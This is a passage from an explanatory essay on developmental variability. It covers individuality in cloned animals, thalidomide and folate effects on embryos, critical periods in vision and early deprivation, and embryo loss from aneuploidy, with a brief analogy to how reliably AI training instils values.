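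| Number of taste organs at a given stage | Typical deviation of about 5% |
| Age at first egg-laying | 157 to 531 days |
| Age at natural death | 437 to 910 days |
| Weight at 164 days | Heaviest about 20 times the lightest |
| Colour pattern | Unique in each of several hundred animals |

The contrast between weight and length comes partly from how the researchers compared the animals. If the animals have the same proportions, a 20-fold difference in weight corresponds to only about a 2.7-fold difference in length. Comparing juveniles at the same stage also removes differences in how fast they develop, while comparing weights at the same age includes them. So growth rate varies much more between crayfish than their form at each stage does.

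Social interaction can increase differences in growth. When Vogt and colleagues put five crayfish sisters of equal size in a tank without shelter, one became dominant within about a month and grew much faster than the subordinates, although all of them were eating. This happened in three groups. Small initial differences in behaviour or physiology may have led to differences in status, which affected growth. But crayfish also grew at different rates when they lived alone, so competition is not the only cause.

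The animals in all such work are only approximately genetically identical. Vogt and colleagues checked 21 animals at two variable sites in the DNA, and *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* has since found that the clone is diverging. New mutations could explain a few odd individuals, but probably not why every animal has a different colour pattern.

### Mice and fish that develop different habits

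Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* describes a 2013 experiment by Freund and colleagues. They kept 40 inbred female mice in one large enclosure for three months and tracked them with radio tags. Each mouse received a score for how evenly it used the whole space. By the end, the variance among the mice's cumulative scores was 22 times what it had been after the first of the experiment's four periods.

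That figure greatly exaggerates how far the mice diverged, because the cumulative score adds each period's result to the previous total. The variance would have risen 16-fold even if every mouse had kept the same distance from the average throughout. A follow-up, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, avoids this problem by scoring each period separately for 38 mice. It still found growing differences, with some mice continuing to explore widely while others settled into a smaller range. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports a similar divergence among 18 mice in a different enclosure.

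In the 2013 experiment, mice that explored more widely tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The correlation was 0.46, so exploration accounted for about a fifth of the variance in new neurons, but this doesn't establish whether either caused the other. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 mice living in a rich environment with 40 in standard cages and found that the first group was more variable only in some traits.

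Mouse pups need their mothers, so they cannot grow up without any social influence. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that ordinary differences in maternal care among inbred mice correlate with differences in their pups' behaviour and brains. A researcher who did not record that care could easily mistake its effects for noise.

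The Amazon molly, a small fish, allows a stricter test. It is a natural clone, and its young need no care. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, separated some fish at birth and raised others in groups of four for the first 7 or 28 days. At seven weeks, they measured how far each fish swam in five minutes, on four occasions. They then calculated repeatability,

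variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals),

which is 0 if fish have no lasting differences and 1 if each always behaves the same way. It was 0.35 in the 31 isolated fish, 0.35 in the 31 that had company for a week, and 0.29 in the 32 that had it for four weeks. Individual habits evidently do not require direct social contact, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of company.

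Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 mollies every three seconds during the day for their first ten weeks. On the first day, differences between fish already accounted for 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed (a repeatability of 0.65). Speed in the first week also predicted speed in the tenth, so these differences were not all due to a temporary condition, such as stress from the move to a new tank.

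The gaps between fish widened with age, which Laskowski and colleagues regard as a sign of positive feedback. But widening gaps alone do not demonstrate feedback, as the equation for children's growth shows. In d(next) = (1 − θ)d(now) + ε, a positive θ shrinks deviations and a negative θ magnifies them. If θ is zero, old deviations persist while new ones accumulate, so individuals still drift apart.

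In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with 107 mollies from 13 mothers and added a predator's smell to the water in about half the tanks. The exposed fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter, but they differed from one another about as much as the unexposed fish did.

The two behaviours they measured varied for different reasons. The identity of a fish's mother accounted for 66% of the variance in swimming speed, and other lasting differences between individuals for only 6%. For time spent near shelter, the figures were 2% and 27%. The mothers were clones too, so their effect on speed must have come from something other than ordinary genetic differences, perhaps nutrients or hormones in the egg. The mothers' own swimming speeds did not predict their offspring's. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother, but with about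 three fish per mother they could easily have missed one.

Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth. The mother's effect on her offspring's speed supports this. The evidence from shelter use is weaker, because its repeatability started low and rose over four weeks, which we would also expect if habits formed after birth.

### Wiring that predicts how straight a fly walks

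In fruit flies, researchers have traced a behavioural difference to a particular group of neurons. A fly in an arena with two black stripes on opposite sides, both out of reach, walks back and forth between them. Some flies keep to a narrow path and others wander. These differences are stable, with correlations of about 0.75 between tests on different days, but they don't seem to be inherited. When researchers bred from the three pairs of flies with the straightest paths and the three with the most winding ones, both sets of offspring showed the same range of behaviour. An experiment with so few pairs could miss a weak genetic influence, but highly inbred strains were also no less variable.

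In flies, some neurons connect the two sides of the visual system. During development, each extends to one of two regions, and random interactions between neighbouring cells determine which, so the wiring on a fly's left and right sides often differs. Among 103 flies, those with more asymmetric wiring in one of the two regions walked straighter. Asymmetry had a correlation of −0.67 with deviation from a straight path and accounted for about 45% of the variance in it. The researchers compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy, or 1,332 pairs, but even among that many, a correlation this strong in 103 flies would almost never arise by chance.

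Silencing the neurons removed the correlation. Covering one eye, which makes what the fly sees asymmetric, made flies walk straighter. Together, these results are good evidence that the asymmetry affects behaviour. The mouse and fish studies did not identify a cause of this kind. The fly results also complicate using asymmetry as a sign of poor development, because the less symmetrical flies performed better.

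### Unavoidable noise or a hedge

Natural selection may have left this variation in place because removing it would be impossible or would do more harm than good, or it may have favoured variation as a hedge against changing conditions. Suppose warm and cold years are equally common and a parent cannot predict which comes next. One type of animal leaves 3 offspring in a warm year and 0.2 in a cold one, while a second type does the reverse. Over ten years with five of each, a lineage of either type alone shrinks to about 8% of its size, because (3 × 0.2)⁵ is about 0.08. A lineage that produces half of each type multiplies by 1.6 every year and grows about 110-fold. All three lineages average 1.6 offspring per animal per year, but the mixed lineage never has a year in which it shrinks to a fifth of its size.

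Some organisms seem to hedge. A few cells in a population of bacteria randomly enter a slow-growing state in which they can survive antibiotics, and the seeds of some plants germinate at different times even under the same conditions. The evidence for hedging in animal behaviour is much weaker. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that hedging could be especially useful to clones, which cannot rely on sex to produce varied offspring, but they consider it equally possible that the variation is noise. Vogt and colleagues had no evidence that any of the variation in their crayfish was adaptive.

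If the variation is a hedge rather than noise, lineages from unpredictable places should produce more varied offspring than lineages from stable ones, even when both grow up in the same laboratory. The extra variation should appear in traits whose best value changes from year to year, and different individuals should do best in different years. Lineages must also have inherited differences in how variable their offspring are, or selection could not have favoured variability. If the variation is only noise, it should be just as common in traits where it brings no benefit.

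*Environmental Adaptation of Genetically Uniform Organisms with the Help of Epigenetic Mechanisms* describes research by Leung and colleagues that comes close to such a test. They studied DNA methylation, the addition of chemical marks that can affect gene expression, in a clonal North American fish. The marks were similar among fish from the same lake but differed between lakes, which suggests that the environment strongly influences them. The researchers also compared lineages from lakes with lineages from less predictable streams. Even a clear difference in methylation between them would not establish hedging unless it changed traits that affect survival.

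Both explanations could be partly true. Molecular noise may cause the variation, while selection reduces it in some traits and permits or favours it in others.

### Reliability trait by trait

These animals differ from one another, but their body plan hardly varies. The fly's brain also has both consistent and variable traits, so even within a single organ, reliability has to be stated separately for each trait. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that the numbers of each cell type and the strongest connections are largely the same between individuals, but that the main neurons of the mushroom body, a region needed for learning about smells, vary considerably. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* describes a group of neurons that connects to only one side of the brain in about 95% of flies and to both sides in the rest.

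This limits how far evidence from embryos can support the argument about small targets. Values are dispositions to behave in certain ways, so evidence that development reliably builds a heart or a limb does not show that development or AI training would produce values as reliably. The closest equivalent of a clone in AI is a model from a second training run that differs only in its random choices. Variation in behaviour is not necessarily failure, since the flies all walked between the stripes and differed mainly in how directly they did so. Whether similar variation in an AI system's values would be harmless depends on which values varied and how precise they needed to be.

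## Teratogens, critical periods and unfamiliar environments

Genetically identical animals raised in ordinary conditions differ mainly in details, but very unusual conditions can disrupt even the body plan. A common hypothesis is that buffering works over the range of conditions a lineage has met and can fail outside it. Selection can favour a buffer against cold if some ancestors developed in the cold, but not against a chemical that none of them encountered.

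Buffering can fail for at least three reasons. A familiar disturbance may be too large, as when the dose of the signal that patterns a worm's vulva falls outside the fourfold range that buffering can handle. A moderate disturbance may arrive while a vulnerable part is forming. Or the disturbance may be of a new kind that no existing mechanism counteracts. The hypothesis predicts failures from unusually large or new disturbances, but even a familiar, moderate one can do harm if it comes at the wrong time.

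### Thalidomide

A teratogen is an agent that causes malformation in an exposed embryo. The best-known example is thalidomide, which the German company Grünenthal began selling as a sedative in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, puts the number of children with severe birth defects at over 10,000. Many had arms with missing or shortened long bones, so the hand grew close to the shoulder. The drug could also damage the ears, eyes, heart, kidneys and gut. The doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified the cause in 1961, and most countries had withdrawn the drug by 1962.

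Nearly all the visible damage from thalidomide came from exposure between days 20 and 36 after fertilization. Researchers worked this out by asking parents and doctors when the mothers had taken the drug. According to *Thalidomide—Then and Now*, exposure between days 20 and 24 led to malformed outer ears, and exposure between days 24 and 30 led to limb defects. Leg defects came from slightly later exposure, between days 27 and 34, which fits with the leg buds appearing about a day after the arm buds. The drug was also unsafe outside days 20 to 36. Earlier exposure could cause miscarriage, and in rats later exposure damaged the brain.

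Within the window, a single 50 mg tablet could cause birth defects in up to half of pregnancies, though a few children with confirmed exposure had no visible defect. The mothers tolerated such doses well, so the dose was extreme only for an embryo at that stage.

Thalidomide interferes with how cells dispose of proteins. Cells tag unwanted proteins for destruction, and a protein called cereblon helps select which ones. *Binding Modes of Thalidomide Derivatives in Cereblon–Neosubstrate Complexes* credits Ito and colleagues with identifying cereblon as thalidomide's main target in 2010. When thalidomide attaches to cereblon, the cell destroys proteins that it would normally keep. In *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* (2018), Donovan, An and colleagues treated human embryonic stem cells for five hours with thalidomide or one of two related drugs, then measured about 10,000 proteins.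 Only SALL4, which regulates other genes during development, including in the limbs, clearly decreased with all three drugs. In another type of human cell, SALL4 took up to 48 hours to recover after the researchers washed out one of the drugs, so a single dose may suppress it for more than a day.

Genetic evidence also points to SALL4. People with one faulty copy of its gene often have missing thumbs or shortened arms, along with defects of the eyes, ears and heart. Doctors have mistaken some of them for thalidomide victims. More than 90% of carriers probably have at least one of these defects. Mice develop normal faces with less than half the usual amount of *Fgf8*, but human embryos apparently cannot lose much SALL4 without harm. Few people inherit a faulty copy, so selection for a buffer against this shortage would have been weak before thalidomide caused it in thousands of embryos.

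The destruction of SALL4 may not fully explain the birth defects. *The contribution of cyclic imide stereoisomers on cereblon-dependent activity* names two other proteins, p63 and PLZF, whose destruction also contributes to the defects. Vargesson emphasizes damage to newly forming blood vessels. Zebrafish exposed to the drug can develop abnormal fins even though it leaves their version of SALL4 intact. But the fish received about 40 times the concentration found in human blood, which could have caused damage in other ways.

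Tests on rodents missed thalidomide's danger. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that mice did not develop the typical defects even at 4,000 mg per kilogram of body weight, while 0.5 mg per kilogram is enough to cause them in humans. Donovan and colleagues found two reasons: mouse cereblon differs from the human version at a critical position, and mouse SALL4 differs in the region that cereblon would have to bind. Thalidomide did not make mouse cells destroy their SALL4 even when the cells were given human cereblon. It did make human cells destroy mouse SALL4 after the researchers changed five of that protein's amino acids to match the human version. Either difference alone would protect a mouse embryo's SALL4. Neither can have evolved as a defence against thalidomide, because mice had never been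 exposed to it.

### Folate and the size of a disturbance

The effects of folate deficiency vary more gradually with dose. Folate is a vitamin that cells need to make DNA. About four weeks after fertilization, a sheet of tissue in the embryo finishes rolling up into the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. If part of the tube stays open, the child may have spina bifida or lack much of the brain. In a large 1995 study in Dublin, Leslie Daly and colleagues found such defects in 6.6 of every 1,000 births to women with the lowest folate levels in their red blood cells, compared with 0.8 per 1,000 among women with the highest.

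Randomized trials have established that low folate is a cause of neural tube defects. *Nutrition, One-Carbon Metabolism and Neural Tube Defects* describes a 1991 trial of 1,817 women who had already had an affected pregnancy. A daily dose of 4 mg of folic acid, the synthetic form of folate, reduced the risk of another by 72%, with six affected pregnancies in the groups that received it and 21 in the groups of similar size that did not. *Folic acid and neural tube defects* reports that the reduction in this trial was 83% among women who started the capsules before conception and continued for several weeks. In a Hungarian trial of women without an earlier affected pregnancy, there were no cases among the 2,104 who took a multivitamin with 0.8 mg of folic acid, and six among the 2,052 who did not. If the vitamins had no effect, the chance of all six cases falling in the second group would be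 about one in 70.

Folate supplements help most where neural tube defects are common. In a non-randomized Chinese study, 0.4 mg a day reduced the risk by 85% in a high-risk northern region and by 40% in a lower-risk southern region. We would expect this if the benefit of extra folate levels off once a woman has enough. Hursthouse, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Folate Status of Reproductive Age Women and Neural Tube Defect Risk*, therefore judged supplements by whether they raised women's blood folate to the level that Daly's group had linked to low risk. Timing also matters, because the neural tube closes before many women know they are pregnant.

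### Phenocopies

The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt coined the word phenocopy for an abnormality that is caused by an environmental shock but resembles the effect of a known mutation. Examples include the missing crossveins in Waddington's flies and some thalidomide injuries, which resemble the effects of *SALL4* mutations. Resembling a genetic defect does not make a phenocopy hereditary. Vargesson cites a Swedish study that found no such injuries in the children of thalidomide survivors.

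Thalidomide imitates *SALL4* mutations because both reduce the same protein. Heat is harder to explain, because it affects the whole fly yet imitates a mutation in one gene, and heating flies at different times imitates different mutations. Matsushita and Raju (2026), in *Evolution of phenocopying in a dynamical model of developmental trajectories*, looked for an explanation in simulated networks of 40 components. These worked much like Siegal and Bergman's gene networks, except that the components' levels changed continuously. They evolved populations of 120 networks, selecting for how closely three components followed a set course over time. For comparison, they also drew networks at random from those that followed the course well enough.

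They then imitated an environmental shock by shifting all 40 levels at one moment, and a mutation by replacing two of the 1,600 numbers that set how the components affect one another. After either disturbance, the evolved networks usually stayed closer to their normal course than the random ones did. When the evolved networks left that course, they tended to follow one of a few alternatives, and shocks and mutations often led to the same ones. The random networks failed in more varied ways. In one evolved network, shocks produced three abnormal courses, each only when the shock came at certain times.

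Basins of attraction help explain this result. A shock can push the system across a boundary into another basin, while a mutation can move the boundary so that the undisturbed system ends up in the other basin. If there are few basins nearby, both disturbances will often lead to the same one, and evolved networks did have fewer attractors. Selection on the whole course seems to have been important, since all the networks evolved that way produced phenocopies, but only 34 of 200 did when selection acted on just the endpoint.

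The model is abstract and has no equivalent of an embryo's death, so it leaves out shocks that destroy development rather than redirect it. But it does suggest why real embryos often fail in orderly ways. These failures can still be severe, as the missing bones of thalidomide survivors show.

### Critical periods

A disturbance can also be the absence of something that development relies on. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens. When they reopened it weeks later, very few cells in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kittens were almost blind in that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for much longer had no such effect. During roughly the first three months of a kitten's life, its two eyes compete for connections in the brain, and the open eye had taken over connections from the closed one.

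*Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* distinguishes a sensitive period, when experience has an unusually strong effect, from a critical period, when a missing experience causes a permanent loss. Babies born with dense cataracts in both eyes can see light but no patterns until they have surgery. *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* reports that each extra week of this deprivation in the first three to four months causes a lasting reduction in how sharply they see.

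Different abilities have different critical periods. *Plasticity of the Dorsal “Spatial” Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* describes Ellemberg and colleagues' study of how well people perceive the overall direction of many moving elements. People deprived of patterned vision from birth for three to eight months were strongly impaired. Those who saw normally at first and lost patterned vision between the ages of 8 and 57 months were not, even though some were deprived for longer. Other abilities survive late surgery. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* reports that people born with cataracts and operated on late still experience the illusion that the smaller of two equally heavy objects weighs more.

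Nearly every sighted ancestor saw patterns from soon after birth, so there was little selection for brains that could develop normal vision without seeing them. The brain relies on this input much as the body relies on vitamin C from food.

Romanian orphanages under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu often left children malnourished and confined to cots, with few toys and little human contact. After his fall in 1989, British families adopted some of these children. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* describes a study that has followed 165 of the adoptees, who had spent between 1 and 43 months in institutions (12.5 on average). *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that those who left within six months were largely unaffected. Those who stayed longer had more problems with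 attention and social behaviour, often into adulthood.

Recovery varied by trait and by person. The University of Southampton's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* (2017) reports that many adoptees who had stayed longer than six months had an IQ below 80 as children, but reached the normal range by early adulthood. About a fifth of those with long stays never developed mental health problems. Yet *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (Mackes, Golm and colleagues, 2020) reports that, as young adults, 67 of the Romanian adoptees had brains on average 8.6% smaller than those of 21 British adoptees who had not lived in institutions. Each extra month of deprivation was associated with a 0.27% reduction. At that rate, the whole difference would take about 32 months to produce, far longer than the average stay, so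 either the first months did most of the harm or the groups differed in other ways.

These children entered institutions soon after birth, so those who stayed longest were also the oldest when they left, and it is hard to tell whether the length of deprivation or the child's age mattered more. Families may also have chosen healthier children to adopt first, a problem that a randomized trial in Bucharest avoids. Researchers assigned 136 institutionalized children aged 6 to 31 months either to foster care or to the usual care, and followed them to ages 16 to 18. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines the results. Foster care raised IQ by 0.39 standard deviations and led to a drop of 0.61 standard deviations in symptoms of a disorder in which children withdraw from their caregivers. It had no detectable overall effect on attention problems.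 Most children in the comparison group also moved to families eventually, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit of leaving an institution.

Within the foster group, children placed earlier did better at three and a half on a combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity. By age 16 this advantage was too small to detect. The children were placed between about 7 and 33 months, so the result counts against a sharp cut-off in that range but cannot rule out an earlier one at six months. Recovery was also incomplete. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that at age four the foster children still scored lower on cognitive tests than children who had never lived in an institution.

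### Short sight and hidden risks of disease

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that worked well in a lineage's earlier environment causes harm in a new one. Short sight, or myopia, is a likely example. For an eye to see distant objects clearly, its length must suit the focusing power of its lens and cornea. Feedback adjusts this length during growth. If researchers fit a chick with a lens that moves the image behind the retina, the eye grows longer until the image is sharp. When they remove the lens, the chick is short-sighted because feedback has matched the eye's length to the added lens.

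Human myopia has spread too fast for genetic change to explain. In a 1969 study in northern Alaska, only 2 of 131 Inuit adults who had grown up in isolated communities were short-sighted, compared with more than half of their children and grandchildren. A 2012 study found myopia in 96.5% of 19-year-old male conscripts in Seoul. Time spent indoors is probably part of the cause, perhaps because bright light makes the retina release a substance that slows the eye's growth. Mingguang He and colleagues ran a trial in 12 primary schools in Guangzhou and found that 30.4% of children became short-sighted over three years in the schools that added 40 minutes outdoors each day, compared with 39.5% in the others. Schooling and close work may account for some of the remaining cases.

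Twin studies nevertheless attribute most of the variation in short sight within modern populations to genes. Genetic differences that once had little visible effect on eyesight may now largely determine who needs glasses. In 2009 the geneticist Greg Gibson proposed a similar explanation for many common diseases, such as diabetes and asthma. He suggested that long selection had buffered human physiology, but that recent changes in our genes, diet and way of life pushed it out of its buffered range and exposed cryptic genetic variation that contributes to these diseases.

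Changes in lifestyle can affect these diseases. A 2006 study found diabetes in 38% of Pima people in Arizona but 6.9% of a closely related Pima population in Mexico that lived more traditionally. Some genetic effects also depend on when people grew up. In the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts, the association between a variant of the gene *FTO* and body weight was stronger in people born after about 1942.

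A threshold for disease, like the one that could have hidden variation in Waddington's flies, could produce much of this pattern without any loss of buffering. Suppose genes account for half the variance in people's total risk, and a new diet raises everyone's total by the same amount, so that the share of people with the disease rises from 2% to 10%. For someone with average genetic risk, the chance of disease rises from 0.2% to 3.5%. For someone whose genetic risk is two standard deviations above average, it rises from 18% to 57%. The gap between them triples, even though each gene variant adds as much to the total as before. Gibson's hypothesis also requires the variants' effects on the total to grow.

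Nagpal, Tandon and Gibson looked for such growth in 2022, using data on about 409,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They compared people with different diets, habits and circumstances, and adjusted for disease being more common in some conditions than others. In harmful conditions, genetic risk tended to have more influence than expected for body mass index, as Gibson's hypothesis predicts, but less than expected for waist-to-hip ratio, which suggests buffering. The participants were not assigned to these conditions at random, so other differences between them may have affected the results. The hypothesis is plausible for some traits but not yet established as a general explanation of modern disease.

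### New conditions tolerated and old ones that harm

Embryos can also withstand conditions that their ancestors never met. Since 1978, more than ten million children have been born after fertilization in a laboratory, where the embryo typically spends its first two to six days in a dish. Most are healthy, although some complications are slightly more common. These conditions are only partly new, since clinics control the temperature, acidity and nutrients to suit the embryo. Matsushita and Raju's simulation is a clearer example, because their evolved networks resisted sudden shocks despite having experienced none during evolution. This was apparently because the networks that tolerated mutations also tolerated shocks.

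Famine counts against the hypothesis, because people have gone hungry throughout history and yet famine still harms development. In the winter of 1944–45, a German blockade cut official rations in the western Netherlands to well below 1,000 calories a day. Babies whose mothers went hungry late in pregnancy were lighter at birth, and people conceived at the height of the famine later had about twice the usual risk of schizophrenia. A study in and around the Chinese city of Wuhu found a similar rise in schizophrenia during the Great Leap famine, from 0.84% of people born in 1959 to 2.15% of those born in 1960. Fewer women conceive in a famine and fewer babies survive, so the survivors may be unusual in other ways, but the similar results in both countries make a real effect likely.

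Ancestors' exposure to a disturbance is only a rough guide to whether an embryo can withstand it. A fetus cannot build tissue without nutrients, even if its ancestors often went hungry, and a mother who gave up too much of her own might die before she could have more children. Selection is also weaker against harm that appears late in life. It is often more informative to know which process a disturbance affects, and whether that process has spare capacity or feedback that can correct the change.

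## Loss of faulty embryos before birth

Most of the studies of thalidomide, folate and famine counted defects in children who survived to birth. Probably about half of human embryos die before then, and those with serious faults die far more often than the rest. Some of the uniformity among newborns therefore comes from the loss of faulty embryos rather than from accurate development.

### How many embryos die, and when

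An embryo begins to attach to the womb, or implant, six or seven days after fertilization. The first outward sign of pregnancy, a missed period, comes about a week later. If the embryo dies before then, the woman usually never knows it existed. But from around implantation, the embryo produces human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), the hormone that pregnancy tests detect.

Wilcox and colleagues (1988), in *Incidence of early loss of pregnancy*, used this hormone to find hidden losses. They collected daily urine samples from 221 healthy women who were trying to conceive, over 707 menstrual cycles. They counted a pregnancy only if hCG stayed above a threshold for three days in a row, and set the threshold by comparison with 28 women who had tied fallopian tubes. Of the 198 pregnancies they counted, about 22% ended before anyone recognized them, and later miscarriages brought the total loss after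 implantation to 31%. The hidden losses were rarely a sign of infertility, since 95% of the women who had one had a recognized pregnancy within the next two years.

No test detects a naturally conceived embryo before it implants, so researchers have to infer losses in the first week. Jarvis (2016) did this in *Estimating limits for natural human embryo mortality* by reanalysing data from Wilcox and colleagues and two similar later studies. About 28% of the women in the first study seemed to have low fertility, and including them would have made embryos look more fragile than they are. Among the others, implantation occurred in 43% of cycles. If sperm and egg met in 80% of cycles, as Jarvis assumed, about 54% of those meetings led to implantation (0.43/0.80).

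That 54% is the chance of fertilization multiplied by the chance that a fertilized egg implants, and nobody knows either figure. If neither is higher than 90%, neither can be lower than 60%. Adding the recorded losses after implantation gives a range for the whole of pregnancy:

| Out of 100 fertilized eggs | If 90% implant | If 60% implant |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | 90 | 60 |
| Become a recognized pregnancy | 70 | 47 |
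| Survive to birth | 62 | 41 |

The other two studies gave similar results, and Jarvis proposed that 40 to 60% of embryos die between fertilization and birth. The assumption about sperm and egg meeting is a guess, though, and couples vary widely. *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* (Jarvis, 2017) cites an estimate that sex two days before ovulation leads to pregnancy 5% of the time for couples near the bottom of the range and 83% for those near the top, so couples near the top can't be losing many embryos.

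Many textbooks and reviews say that 70% or more of human embryos are lost before birth. One common source is a 1975 article in *The Lancet* by Roberts and Lowe. They guessed how often married women in their twenties in England and Wales had unprotected sex near ovulation, and assumed that half of those occasions produced an embryo. This gave 2.26 million embryos in a year with 505,000 births, a loss of 78%. Jarvis found that lowering four of the guesses by a quarter and lengthening the assumed menstrual cycle by three days cuts the loss to 22%, while changing them all in the other direction raises it to 92%.

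The other main source is the work of Arthur Hertig and John Rock, who began searching for embryos in tissue from gynaecological operations in 1938. They found 34 embryos in 107 women who were likely to have conceived. Hertig's estimate that 30% of embryos die before implantation depends heavily on eight embryos that had not yet implanted, four of which were abnormal. The estimate would have been 13% if three had been abnormal and 48% if five had. With five, the same calculation would also have implied that sperm had fertilized 111% of the eggs.

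The highest estimates also conflict with how often couples conceive. If 90% of embryos died, at most 10% of cycles could end in a birth, but couples succeed in about 20 to 30%. Such estimates have still had some influence. *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* (Jarvis, 2020) describes a 2002 English court case about the morning-after pill in which the judge, relying on expert witnesses, said that not much more than a quarter of fertilized eggs reach implantation. Jarvis estimates that 60 to 90% do.

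### The wrong number of chromosomes

A human cell normally has 46 chromosomes, in 23 pairs. Aneuploidy means having extra or missing chromosomes. A cell with three copies of a chromosome has a trisomy, and a cell with only one has a monosomy. Either changes the dose of hundreds of genes at once. According to *Developmental potential of aneuploid human embryos cultured beyond implantation*, aneuploidy accounts for about half of early pregnancy losses.

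In vitro fertilization (IVF) clinics often test a few cells from five-day-old embryos, and researchers have recently pooled the results. Carioscia, Biddanda and colleagues (2026), in *Common variation in meiosis genes shapes human recombination and aneuploidy*, analysed 139,416 embryos and found aneuploidy (one or more missing or extra chromosomes) in 29.8%. Picchetta, Ottolini and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal age and genome-wide failure of meiotic recombination*, found it in 27.6% of about 94,000. Another 1.1% of the embryos in this second study had a whole set of chromosomes too many or too few, an error that causes about 10% of pregnancy losses.

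About 91% of the abnormal chromosomes in Carioscia and colleagues' data came from the mother. Before a woman is born, her eggs begin the divisions that halve their chromosome number, then pause for decades until ovulation. During the pause, exchanges of DNA called crossovers and ring-shaped proteins called cohesins hold the paired chromosomes together. If there are too few crossovers, or the cohesins deteriorate with age, the chromosomes can separate too early and end up in the wrong cell. In the data, aneuploid embryos, which have extra or missing chromosomes, had fewer crossovers, even on their normal chromosomes.

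The risk therefore rises with the mother's age, though not steadily. *Factors associated with de novo aneuploidy across different preimplantation genetic testing cycles* reports that it stays fairly low between 26 and 30 and begins to climb steeply at about 35. *Aneuploidy Patterns and Chaotic Embryos in IVF* describes a small Romanian sample of 230 embryos, in which 29.6% were aneuploid among women aged 25 to 30 and 68.7% among those over 40. Carioscia and colleagues found no detectable effect of the father's age in their much larger sample.

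Some faulty embryos had already died before these tests. When a chromosome goes to the wrong cell, one cell gains it and another loses it, so we might expect about as many monosomies (a missing chromosome) as trisomies (an extra one). Carioscia and colleagues counted 34,511 monosomies and 57,974 trisomies. There were probably fewer monosomies because many embryos with a missing chromosome had stopped developing within five days.

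Few of the remaining aneuploid embryos survive to birth. In two trials, doctors transferred embryos to the womb without using their chromosome test results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy* reports that 4 of 99 embryos with an aneuploid result led to a live birth in the first trial, and none of 102 did in the second. Those four may have been normal embryos that the test misclassified.

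### Whether the womb screens embryos

Faulty embryos might stop developing on their own, or the mother's body might detect and reject them. Many certainly stop without any involvement of the womb. McCoy, Summers and colleagues (2023), in *Meiotic and mitotic aneuploidies drive arrest*, followed 1,232 normally fertilized eggs in an IVF laboratory, and about half stopped developing within a week. Of the stopped embryos they tested, 94% had the wrong number of chromosomes (aneuploidy), compared with 69% of those that continued. Both figures are high partly because the women were 39 on average. Of the embryos with normal chromosomes, 16% stopped, compared with 36% of those whose only errors seemed to come from the egg or sperm and 55 to 64% of those with errors from the embryo's own cell divisions. Errors from the embryo's own divisions tended to affect more chromosomes.

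The timing makes sense because an embryo's first divisions rely largely on materials from the egg, so a wrong dose of genes matters more once the embryo starts using its own genes. But a smaller study, *Metabolic and epigenetic dysfunctions underlie the arrest*, found aneuploidy in only 6 of 23 embryos that had stopped developing, about the same share as in normal ones. It inferred chromosome numbers from gene expression, a less direct method than sequencing DNA, and with so few embryos the true share could be considerably higher. Conditions in the dish may also stop some embryos that would have survived in a womb.

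Researchers have also kept embryos alive in dishes past the age of implantation, without maternal tissue. *Complex aneuploidy triggers autophagy and p53-mediated apoptosis* describes work by Shahbazi and colleagues in which embryos with only one copy of chromosome 21 stopped developing soon after that age, while those with three copies of chromosome 15 or 21 continued. *Stem Cell-Based Trophoblast Models to Unravel the Genetic Causes of Human Miscarriages* adds that all the embryos with several chromosome errors had stopped developing by day 12. Trisomy 15 is almost always fatal before birth, so embryos with it must usually die later.

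The idea that the womb screens embryos comes largely from an experiment by Teklenburg, Salker and colleagues (2010), reported in *Natural Selection of Human Embryos*. They treated cells from the womb lining with hormones to imitate the change the lining undergoes in each menstrual cycle, then placed one embryo on each of 41 cultures. Over three days, 30 embryos stopped developing and 11 continued. Womb cells next to the stopped embryos released less of seven substances thought to affect implantation. The developing embryos had almost no effect, and untreated womb cells did not respond to either kind of embryo.

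This shows that womb cells can respond differently to a failing embryo, but not that they cause its failure. The embryos may already have been dying, particularly since all of them had been frozen and thawed. The womb cells came from a single woman, and nobody tested the embryos' chromosomes. In later work, *Embryo biosensing by uterine natural killer cells determines endometrial fate decisions* (Kong, Almansa Ordoñez and colleagues, 2021) attributes the sensing to a type of immune cell in the womb lining. *The Role of Immunologic Factors in Endometrial Receptivity*, a 2026 review, treats it as established that the womb can sense an embryo's quality. That seems too strong if it means that the womb rejects embryos that could otherwise have continued developing.

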